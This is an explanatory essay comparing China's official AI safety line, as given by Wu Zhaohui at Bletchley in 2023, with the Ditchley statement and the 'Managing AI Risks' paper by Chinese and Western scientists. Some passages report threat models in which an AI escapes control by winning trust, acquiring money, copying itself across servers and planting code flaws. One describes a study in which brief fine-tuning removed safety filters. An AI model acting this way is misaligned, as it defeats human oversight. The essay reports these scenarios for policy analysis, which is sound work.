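# Wu Zhaohui's official line and Chinese scientists' calls for stronger AI risk controls

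## What did Wu Zhaohui say for China at Bletchley?

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, led its delegation to the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He spoke at the opening session, and the same day China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a joint text on the risks of AI. A day earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had called in the Ditchley statement for policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI. The Berkeley research centre CHAI announced the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Wu's remarks can be read as close to that appeal or as avoiding it, depending largely on which sentences one chooses.

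### The summit and the row over China

The British hosts wanted to talk about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2023 these were the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A week before the summit, the prime minister set out the concerns in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He listed chemical and biological weapons, fraud, cyber-attacks and what he considered the least likely and most extreme case, humanity losing control of AI altogether. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Sunak also quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People in the field use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

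Rishi Sunak did not claim that humanity was likely to lose control of AI. He said some experts think it will never happen and nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He had modest aims for the summit: a first international statement on what the risks are, and an expert panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to report on the state of the science. He did not propose new laws, and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

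Inviting China still caused trouble in Sunak's own party. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* that Truss, his predecessor, had asked him to cancel the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a meeting. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, saw the invitation as appeasement. Some critics of China disagreed with them. The MP Bob Seely, for example, thought the invitation was broadly good news because he saw no sense in excluding a country from a conversation before it had started.

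The objectors could point out that ministers had described China as an "epoch-defining" challenge and had kept the Chinese firm Huawei out of Britain's 5G network, as Chatham House recalled in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. But he planned to have Chinese officials attend only the first day and to keep the second for like-minded countries. Beijing accepted the invitation while apparently leaving itself room to pull out at the last minute.

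### What the signers agreed to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, locates the main safety risks in general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the time, and in narrower systems that could do similar harm. The signers single out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They accept that harm might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something other than what its makers wanted. The document's strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

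The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are weaker than its description of the risks. Governments resolve to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each will develop risk-based policies at home, which may differ with "national circumstances". They will support an international network of research on frontier safety and meet again in 2024. Developers of the most powerful systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the signers only encourage them to be open about their plans. The text contains no capability limits, inspections or penalties. In NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash* (2023), CNBC's reporter found executives and policymakers disappointed at the lack of actual policy steps.

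So signing required little of China, but it put the Chinese government on record as saying that frontier models could cause catastrophe without anyone intending it. That is more explicit about the danger than anything reporters quoted from Wu's speech.

### The speech

Wu had a research background in the subject. He was born in Wenzhou in 1966, earned a doctorate in computer science at Zhejiang University in 1993, and became known for his work on cyborg intelligence, research on joining living brains with computers. He was the university's president from 2015 to 2022 and had been vice-minister for about a year when he came to Bletchley. He has been a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading state research body, since April 2024.

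Wu's exact words at the summit are slightly uncertain because the English versions differ. They come from an official translation that news agencies quoted and from a summary by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. On international institutions, Coulter, Sandle and James, reporting for Reuters, have Wu offering to contribute to "an international mechanism with global participation in governance framework", while CNBC's version has "a governance framework based on wide consensus". Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) refers to universal participation and broad consensus. The general meaning is the same, but the wording is too uncertain to support an argument that depends on one adjective.

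Wu began by saying China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides. That included the United States, whose commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the stage. He named no forum or date. The international mechanism was similarly open-ended, but the call for wide participation had a clear enough purpose, since two days earlier the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China, had announced its own AI code of conduct.

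Wu then said that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. He called for cooperation in sharing AI knowledge and making the technology public "on open source terms". Officials usually say "open source" where the more exact term is open release, meaning that a developer publishes a model so that anyone can download, run and change it. The developer cannot recall copies once they are out, which is why open release worries people who fear misuse. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate in which some saw special safety risks in open models and others saw gains for innovation and transparency.

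Wu came closest to the scientists' concerns in remarks reported in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK. He called for a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, for using AI to prevent risks, and for ensuring that "AI always remains under human control". He did not explain how control might fail or what should happen to a system that failed a test, and the reported remarks don't mention extinction.

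Xinhua attributes the demand for a larger voice for developing countries to "the Chinese delegation", so Wu may have made it in his speech or a colleague may have made it in a later session. China was also speaking for itself, since the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) described the delegation's aims as those of "a developing country". Xinhua's summary adds the principle that governments should attach equal importance to development and security, a pairing that recurs throughout the official line.

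### A speech written two weeks earlier

Wu was mostly repeating the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of eleven proposals that Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October 2023. Xi was speaking in Beijing at a forum for the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI, noted that Wu referred to the initiative in his remarks. Its official English text, which China (2025) later filed with a United Nations commission on science and technology, matches the quotations from Reuters and RTHK almost phrase for phrase.

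| Subject | Wu at Bletchley | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever a country's "size and scale" | The same phrase, whatever a country's "size, strength, or social system" |
| Open release | Share knowledge and publish AI "on open source terms" | Share knowledge and publish AI "under open-source terms" |
| Testing | "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | The same phrase, with "tiered and category-based management" added |
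| Human control | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | The same phrase, as a task for "R&D entities" |
| AI against AI risks | "encourage the use of AI technology to prevent risks" | "encourage the use of AI technologies to prevent AI risks" |

Wu's remarks even repeated an odd translation from the Initiative. The English wording makes "social security" a condition of AI development, which suggests pensions, but the Initiative's Chinese original uses 社会安全, meaning the safety of society.

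Wu was delivering a position that the head of state had already approved, so his sentence on human control is good evidence of the official line but almost none of what Wu himself feared. In the fuller text, the duty to keep AI under human control falls on the organisations that research and develop it. They should also make their systems more explainable and predictable, and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The text pairs testing by risk level with "agile governance" but doesn't define the levels. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international body to govern AI, but stops short of proposing one. The same paragraph includes a demand for more representation of developing countries, which form the majority of the UN's members.

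Wu seems to have left out one passage of the Initiative. Directly after the lines on equal rights and open release, the Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". None of the reports from Bletchley mentions Wu repeating this. It is more likely that he dropped it, out of politeness to his hosts or to the Americans on the stage, than that reporters left it out. CNBC's story was about the technology dispute between China and the United States and would very likely have used such a line.

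### The chip rules in the background

The coercive measures were American export controls. On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement, the US Department of Commerce tightened the controls it had imposed a year earlier. The new rules blocked the sale and resale to China of advanced AI chips and of chipmaking equipment. They covered the H800 and A800, two processors that the American firm Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the 2022 limits. Many Chinese developers of generative AI relied on these chips. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and the market economy.

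Chatham House read the Initiative's language on barriers and coercion as a reference to these controls. Chatham House seems right about the target, but the drafters are unlikely to have written eleven proposals overnight and were probably thinking of all the controls since 2022.

*Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also took Wu's line about every nation's right to develop AI as an allusion to the chip restrictions. On this reading, Wu's defence of open release protected a practice that benefits China and that some in the West were beginning to retreat from.

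The Initiative strongly supports the first half of this interpretation. Wu's sentence on equal rights comes from a paragraph that ends by condemning supply-chain disruption, and officials in Beijing would have known the rest of it. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Washington's chip rules restricted hardware, and the retreat from open release was at that point mostly a debate among Western experts and companies. A call for open technology also appeals to poorer countries, whose support China was already seeking, so Wu could have meant it both ways.

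Drexel concluded that anyone who saw the two powers coming together at Bletchley was missing the larger picture. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was less sure. Trager pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though their relations were bad in almost every other respect.

### The second day

On 2 November Sunak announced an agreement to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the French firm Mistral. They supported testing models before and after deployment for dangers to national security and society, and governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used. Neither China nor any Chinese company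 is on the list, although Chinese firms had attended the summit.

Accounts conflict about where Wu was that Thursday. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that the second day's talks did not include Chinese representatives, and the American broadcaster VOA reported that China took no part. CGTN reported that the delegation attended on both days. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks (2023)* places Wu in closed-door meetings of government leaders, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. These accounts could all be roughly true if the Chinese delegation stayed at Bletchley and joined some other meeting. The sources do not disagree about the testing agreement itself.

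A week before the summit, Britain was already planning to leave China out, so the absence should not be read as a Chinese refusal. When reporters asked, Sunak defended inviting China to some parts of the summit and not others as a balance between engagement and protection against risk. Wu had called for testing by risk level on the Wednesday, and the hosts settled a testing plan without him the next day. They did keep China in the slower scientific work. Every country present welcomed the report on the state of the science that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, was to lead, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries.

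### Wu before and after

Two other speeches give some idea of how Wu talked about AI at home. On 9 June 2023 he gave a keynote at a large AI conference in Beijing. A Chinese business newspaper reported it, and CSIS translated the report as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu's theme was economic. He said ChatGPT had hastened the arrival of general AI and was leading a new industrial revolution, which would change the division of labour in content production, remake search and advertising, and favour whoever had the computing power, algorithms and data. He expected brains and machines together to produce new forms of intelligence, including "superintelligence", that would become more valuable and more disruptive over time. Four months later Sunak used the same word for the kind of AI that humanity might lose control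 of. In the June report, Wu hoped for cooperation and open sharing and did not dwell on catastrophe, though a business newspaper may well have left out any such remarks.

On 24 March 2024, Wu spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual state-run conference in Beijing. He again spent most of his time on growth, covering industry, new business models and robots in the home. *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the session on AI development and governance, reports that he then listed risks, including cheaply produced falsehoods that erode public trust, loss of privacy, and emotional dependence on AI products. He also gave a new warning, that AI's intelligence may surpass that of humans in some domains and will also threaten humanity's common interests. He said that living with AI while keeping it safe and controllable was a major challenge for the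 whole world.

This is a single, vague sentence. "Some domains" could refer to something as narrow as chess, and "common interests" is much weaker than a mention of extinction. In the same speech, Wu urged China to explore several routes to general AI and to speed up original breakthroughs. Still, a serving vice-minister had linked a threat to humanity to machines surpassing people, not only to misuse by criminals or careless companies. Neither the June report nor the text of the Initiative contains a similar statement. Wu left the ministry the month after the speech.

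## What did the Chinese scientists ask for?

In the week before Wu spoke at Bletchley, prominent Chinese scientists put their names to two warnings about advanced AI, a paper on 26 October 2023 and the Ditchley statement on 31 October. The two are easy to confuse because Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio appear on both, and both ask for a third of AI research money to go to safety. The press coverage made them harder to tell apart, because Henshall described the paper in *Time* while the *Financial Times* reported the statement.

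### A paper and a statement

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) has 24 authors. Besides Bengio, they include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The paper begins with the speed of change. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later such systems were writing software. According to the paper, there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Companies could soon afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones, and they were trying to build autonomous AI, meaning systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. Nobody knows how to align such a system reliably with complex values, so it might acquire harmful goals by accident or because someone put them there.

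People could then lose control in two ways. A capable system might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and plant security flaws in the code it writes. Even without such scheming, companies and armies might stop paying humans to check AI decisions, because those that kept paying would lose out to rivals that didn't. The authors think the result could be "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

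The scientists want regulators to register models, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports, monitor supercomputers and test powerful systems before release. They say developers should be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Governments should be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. Until such laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Small, predictable models and academic research should be exempt from most of these requirements.

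*Science* published a later version as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" on 20 May 2024. The University of Oxford promoted it in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), just before the second AI summit, in Seoul. Tsinghua University in Beijing published a full Chinese translation.

The statement came out of the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Yao, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the meeting at Ditchley Park. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang headed, dates it to 18–20 October, so it opened on the day Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, but only some of them signed the statement. The same text also circulates under another name, as in AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford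 Statement (2023)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The entry marks the statement as "enacted", although it is not binding.

| | Ditchley statement | *Managing AI Risks* |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 31 October 2023 | 26 October 2023 |
| Names | 19 signatories | 24 authors |
| From Chinese institutions | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, HongJiang Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi |
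| Form | Short list of recommendations | Argued paper with references |
| Requests missing from the other text | Shutdown of every copy of a system that crosses a red line | Legal liability, whistleblower protection, power to pause development |

Six people are on both lists: the four convenors, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and technology at Toronto.

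### The Chinese names

Yao is the most eminent Chinese signatory. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on the theory of computation. In 2023 he was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ya-Qin Zhang had been president of Baidu, the company behind the chatbot Ernie, before he became founding dean of Tsinghua AIR.

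Yi Zeng directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had founded a Center for Long-term AI. In 2019 he led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical guidelines for research and governance. Sources give HongJiang Zhang different titles at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. CHAI lists him as chairman, Tsinghua AIR as adviser, and the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website as founding chairman. The titles may date from different times.

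Neither Zeng nor HongJiang Zhang co-wrote the paper. Its other two Chinese authors work on government and policy. Xue Lan was dean of Schwarzman College and of the institute for international AI governance, both at Tsinghua University. Gao Qiqi headed the political science institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. AI Safety in China noted that both sat on an expert committee on AI governance under Wu's ministry.

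### From misuse to existential risk

The statement makes its case for existential risk in one paragraph, which begins with misuse. People can easily get around the safety filters that developers build into frontier AI. The models already produce convincing misinformation and may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

The claim about filters had good support at the time. AI Safety in China described an experiment in which researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara further trained openly released models on 100 malicious examples, using one graphics processor for one hour. The models then produced harmful content and remained largely as useful as before.

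The signatories also see "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They add that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. Taking the risks together, they believe AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades".

The phrase "taken together" matters because the dangers don't all threaten humanity's survival equally. Terrorists with an AI-designed weapon could kill enormous numbers of people without ending humanity, and weak institutions would mostly make other disasters worse. Loss of control leads most directly to extinction or permanent collapse, but it is also the one that depends on systems nobody had built. The paper describes how it would happen, but the statement does not.

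One of the Bletchley discussions, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, addressed the same question. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of roundtable summaries, records that participants thought current models posed no existential risk but saw too little evidence to rule one out for future models. This is compatible with the scientists' use of "may", though the tone is much calmer.

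### How the controls would work

**Registration.** Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold would have to register it with the government, including open-source copies and modified versions that others build from it. This is meant to let governments see risks as they emerge. The signatories don't say where the threshold should lie or how to measure it. That is a problem because, as Bengio and colleagues concede, developers sometimes discover what a model can do only during training or well after release. To require registration from the start, a government would probably have to use something it could measure in advance, such as the computing power used for training.

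China already had algorithm registration and security reviews, but AI Safety in China pointed out that they did not focus on frontier safety. The 31 security items in a draft standard of 11 October 2023 suggest what officials were looking for. They include discrimination, commercial violations and content contrary to "socialist core values". Testers would put 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers would have to pass. Allowing up to 10 per cent to fail may be sensible for offensive text, but it would be far too lax for instructions on making a biological weapon.

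**Monitoring of data centres.** The signatories mention this in half a sentence and don't say how it would be done. Their reasoning is probably the same as in the paper, which predicts that the most dangerous abilities will appear in a few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Such machines are hard to hide, so a government that tracked their use could notice a large unregistered training run. Governments should also keep track of AI incidents.

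**Independent audits.** Outside auditors would examine the safety of each frontier model and the developer's information security, because someone who stole a model's files could run it without following the rules imposed on the developer. Developers would also give the authorities their risk assessments, their plans for managing risk, and predictions of how a system will behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are useful because a developer that keeps getting them wrong evidently does not understand its own system.

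A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show, and that triggers a mandatory response if it does. The signatories want that response to be the immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies, and they want governments to cooperate to build and preserve the means of doing this. They don't name any red lines. Candidates could include some of the dangerous capabilities that Bengio and colleagues want regulators to test for, such as replicating autonomously, breaking into computer systems, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

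Developers cannot recall copies of a model they have openly released, so shutting down every copy would be very hard. The Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, which Zeng chaired, raised the same problem, according to the UK government's summary. A shutdown rule would therefore work only if developers never openly released a model that might cross a red line. The signatories don't say this, although they do want open copies registered.

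**Proof of safety.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their systems will not cross the red lines. Regulators would not first have to find evidence of danger. Russell said in CHAI's announcement that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

But nobody knew how to supply the proof. Bengio and colleagues write that if advanced autonomous systems existed today, we could neither make them safe nor test their safety properly. Taken literally, the request for proof would have halted work on such systems until scientists knew how to provide it. Bengio and colleagues come closer to admitting this when they ask governments to be ready to pause development until adequate protections exist.

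The signatories call on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. They ask companies to commit to this spending, whereas registration and audits would be compulsory. The paper gives the same fraction for a wider purpose, "safety and ethical use". Neither text defines what counts, so a company could reach the target partly by relabelling existing work, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers.

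AI Safety in China still considered the fixed share a powerful proposal and expected the Chinese convenors' standing to help it in China.

### The English and Chinese texts

CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese is stronger in two places. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. In Chinese, they must (必须) prove it to the regulator in order to obtain its approval (以获得监管机构的批准). A regulator could be dissatisfied without having any power to stop a project, but approval implies that the developer may not go ahead without it, which makes the Chinese request much closer to a licence.

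The other difference is that the signatories sound more certain of the danger in Chinese. The English version says that AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese says that it will (将). Both sentences open with "we believe", so the Chinese is still an opinion.

The Chinese is arguably milder in one place. Aligned AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions" in the English version, but damage or weaken existing "social mechanisms" (社会机制) in the Chinese, a vaguer phrase that refers less obviously to governments. A translator might have chosen it without thinking about politics.

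These differences could all be accidents of drafting, so they are weak evidence. They do count against the idea that the scientists used strong language only with foreigners. Tsinghua AIR posted the complete Chinese text on its website, including the demand for approval and the word "will".

### What the *Financial Times* reported

Many readers learned of the statement through the *Financial Times*. MR Online, a socialist website, quoted the newspaper's summary, in which the scientists call for "an international regulatory body" and for developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

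The statement does not call for an international regulatory body. The signatories ask for an "international coordination process" and a global network of institutions for safety research and governance, and they leave regulation to national governments that cooperate on shutdown. Claiming otherwise would distort any comparison with Beijing's position, because the Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussing an international body within the United Nations. On this point the official line went further than the scientists' text. Zeng's own view was closer to the official line. He told Cui and Chen (2023), for their report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, that only the UN was really suited to inclusive global governance of AI.

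The 30 per cent figure is a smaller error, since the statement gives a minimum of "one third". The rest of the quoted summary, on compulsory registration, audits and shutdown, matches the text well enough.

### Who was at Bletchley?

The *Financial Times* also said that several of the Chinese academics who signed attended the summit. MR Online's retelling called them "Chinese delegates", which makes them sound like part of Wu's delegation.

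The participant list published by the UK government, which hosted the summit, names only organisations (*AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Besides the Chinese government, it includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Alibaba and Tencent from China. Concordia, which attended, mentions the same four in *AI Safety in China*. The UK list omits Tsinghua, where Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang worked, and HongJiang Zhang's Beijing Academy of AI.

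Zeng is therefore the only one of the four whose attendance is well documented. He chaired a roundtable, and Cui and Chen report that he was an invited participant and witnessed the signing of the Bletchley Declaration. The list doesn't rule out that the others came as guests of some other body. But the UK government counted only about 150 representatives at the summit, and someone as famous as Yao would probably have been noticed. The claim that "several" attended looks like an error, perhaps from confusion with the Ditchley meeting, held in England less than two weeks earlier.

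Zeng did use the summit to call for part of what the statement proposed. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes his closing remarks, in which he said every country should have something like an AI safety institute and the institutes should form a network. He also reported his roundtable's worries about open release, which Wu had argued for at the same summit. He said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from open systems such as Linux, but the field now had to ask whether that approach could continue for large AI models, given the risk of misuse.

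## How far apart were they, and were the scientists opposing their government?

Wu and the scientists both wanted people to stay in control of AI, and the Chinese government asked for more than the scientists did on international institutions. They disagreed most over open release, which Wu encouraged and which would defeat the shutdown rule in the Ditchley statement. In the table, the official line means Wu's speech and the text it drew on, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023. The scientists' column draws on the Ditchley statement and the paper.

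| Point | Official line | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome named | Misuse by terrorists and criminals; "unpredictable risks" | Existential risk; in the paper, extinction |
| Human control | AI must "always" remain under it | Proof in advance that a system will not cross red lines, and shutdown if it does |
| Who must be bound | Developers, in general terms; states must not obstruct one another | Developers, by law; states must be able to stop them |
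| Open release | Encouraged | Registration of open copies and modified versions |
| International institutions | UN talks on an institution to govern AI | A "coordination process" and a research network |
| Money for safety | No figure | At least one third of AI research spending |

### Similar words, different consequences

China acknowledged large dangers in both the Bletchley Declaration and the Initiative, which says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity". But neither text mentions extinction.

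That omission matters for policy because regulators can investigate an ordinary disaster and tighten the rules afterward, but nobody could do that after extinction. People who take that risk seriously therefore want proof of safety beforehand. The Initiative calls for "agile governance", "rapid and effective response" and laws that countries establish "gradually", which would suit harms a country can survive and learn from. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, points out that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and adds that "for AI, decades could be too long."

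The official wording on human control is, if anything, stricter than the Ditchley signatories' wording. Wu wanted AI "always" under human control, while the signatories asked for "sufficient" control. But only the signatories attached a procedure to the principle.

They also may not have meant the same thing by control. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that Communist Party leaders had for years wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", apparently thinking of national security and the state's hold over the technology. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) covers both safety and security. Wu more likely meant control in the technical sense, because the Initiative assigns human control to "R&D entities" in the same sentence as explainability and predictability, which are properties of an AI system.

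The scientists wanted governments to compel developers, whereas the Initiative contains no penalties. But Beijing was willing to use some compulsion at home. AI Safety in China reported that Wu's ministry and nine other departments had finalised rules on ethics reviews that October. Under these rules, the authorities must arrange an independent expert review before anyone develops a highly autonomous decision-making system that poses risks to safety or health. This partly meets the scientists' request for approval, although the reviewers would examine a project's purpose and ethical risks and would not require proof that the system won't cross red lines.

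The Initiative's omission of a spending target doesn't show that Beijing rejected the idea, since diplomatic texts rarely set research budgets. Spending one third of AI research budgets on safety would still have been a very large change. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety.

### Where the official line went further

The Initiative's support for UN talks on "an international institution to govern AI" followed an earlier government proposal. In February 2023, the government's concept paper for the Global Security Initiative, Xi's programme on international security, proposed an international mechanism for universal participation and a governance framework based on broad consensus. Wu probably repeated the paper's whole sentence on this at Bletchley, which would explain why Coulter and colleagues and CNBC quote different words.

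A UN institution might not be strict. In July 2023 UN secretary-general António Guterres suggested three models for one: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the body that sets standards for civil aviation; and the UN's climate panel, which assesses research. China's phrase could describe any of them. The Initiative also calls for "consensus-based decision-making", so a single state might be able to block a red line. The national regulators the scientists proposed would have had more power over a developer than a UN body of that kind.

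### A released model crosses a red line

Suppose a company openly releases a capable model in January. Thousands of people download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and some retrain it and publish their own versions. In June a laboratory discovers that the model can copy itself onto other computers without human help. Suppose also that governments have made this ability a red line.

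Under the Ditchley statement, a regulator now orders the immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies. The company switches off its own service, deletes the file from its website and asks other sites to remove the modified versions. But it can't shut down copies people have already downloaded, because these can run without contacting the company, which may not know who has them. Compulsory registration would give the regulator a list of law-abiding users, most of whom would probably delete their copies when told to. The regulator most needs to find the people who never registered, and they may live in countries without such a rule. Guterres made a similar point when he said AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

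The size of the largest models makes their use a little easier to detect. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Fortune (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. Running the full model at a useful speed takes a lot of expensive hardware, which a government that monitored data centres might notice. But the file fits on an ordinary hard disk, and nobody can detect a copy stored offline.

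Under the official line, the company did what Wu asked for at Bletchley when it released the model openly in January. In June, testing by risk level would presumably put the model in the highest category, but the Initiative doesn't say what should happen then. The developer has a duty to keep AI under human control, but it gave up its control of this model five months earlier. So there is a conflict within the Initiative as well as between Wu and the scientists. One paragraph promotes open release, which makes a model easier to review but almost impossible to trace, and the next calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace.

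The two positions could still be reconciled if developers had to test their models first and publish only those below a certain risk level. The Initiative's "tiered and category-based management" leaves room for such a rule. The Ditchley signatories evidently expected some open release to continue, since they asked for open copies to be registered.

How safe this would be depends on the tests, and Bengio and colleagues don't trust existing tests to rule out dangerous abilities. A system that lacked an ability in testing may show it in a slightly different setting or after someone enhances it, and anyone can enhance an openly released model. For exceptionally capable systems, Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to require access controls and security that could withstand state-level hackers. An openly released model couldn't meet those requirements. In his reported remarks,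 Wu made no exception for such systems.

### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

A Chinese official and Yi Zeng, a future Ditchley signatory, had already discussed these dangers at the same meeting. On 18 July 2023 Britain, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened the Council's first debate on AI. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists two outside experts, Zeng and Jack Clark of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng was not speaking for China and introduced his remarks as "my personal view".

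Zeng said existing AI systems only seem intelligent and have no real understanding, so people should not let them make life-and-death decisions or conduct diplomacy. He nevertheless warned that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he said, AI might exploit human weaknesses, and nobody had found a way to guard against that. In the long term, people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding a solution might take decades. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on both problems.

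China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng for the briefing and did not mention extinction, but he came closer to the scientists' position than Wu would in November. He wanted to prevent AI from running away "like a wild horse" and to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He also said people should be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments, in the UN's translation. The English text in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) has "stop button", which is closer to the scientists' idea of termination.

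Zhang Jun also said that leading technology companies should avoid "developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". This suggests that companies should not build some systems at all. Neither this idea nor the button appears in the Initiative or Wu's reported remarks. Zhang may have been thinking mainly of weapons, since the Council deals with war and he mentioned autonomous killing by machines in the same passage. His remarks still show that a Chinese official could talk publicly about stopping AI three months before the scientists did so at Ditchley.

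*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes both men as evidence that China wants to cooperate. Its source for Zeng's speech is the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, which published the speech the next day with the warning of extinction included. Because the text was in English, its publication is better evidence of what Beijing let foreigners read than of debate within China.

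### The ministry's own advisers

Six people from Chinese institutions signed the statement, co-wrote the paper or did both, and three of them, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi and Zeng, advised the ministry that sent Wu to Bletchley. The ministry had set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. Xue chaired it, and Gao and Zeng were members. Zeng dates his membership to 2019 in a list of his posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. Xue was also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to his Schwarzman College profile, *Lan Xue*.

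The committee had looked beyond everyday harms from the start. Its first principles, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), call for controllable AI and for research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Its ethical norms of September 2021, in English in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), are more specific. They give people the right to "terminate AI system operations at any time", followed by the sentence "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

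Xi's Initiative contained almost the same sentence two years later, and Wu repeated it at Bletchley. So where Wu came closest to the scientists, his words matched a text from a committee that one of the paper's authors chaired. Sheehan sees the Initiative as echoing the norms, and as a sign that the party leadership had endorsed the principle.

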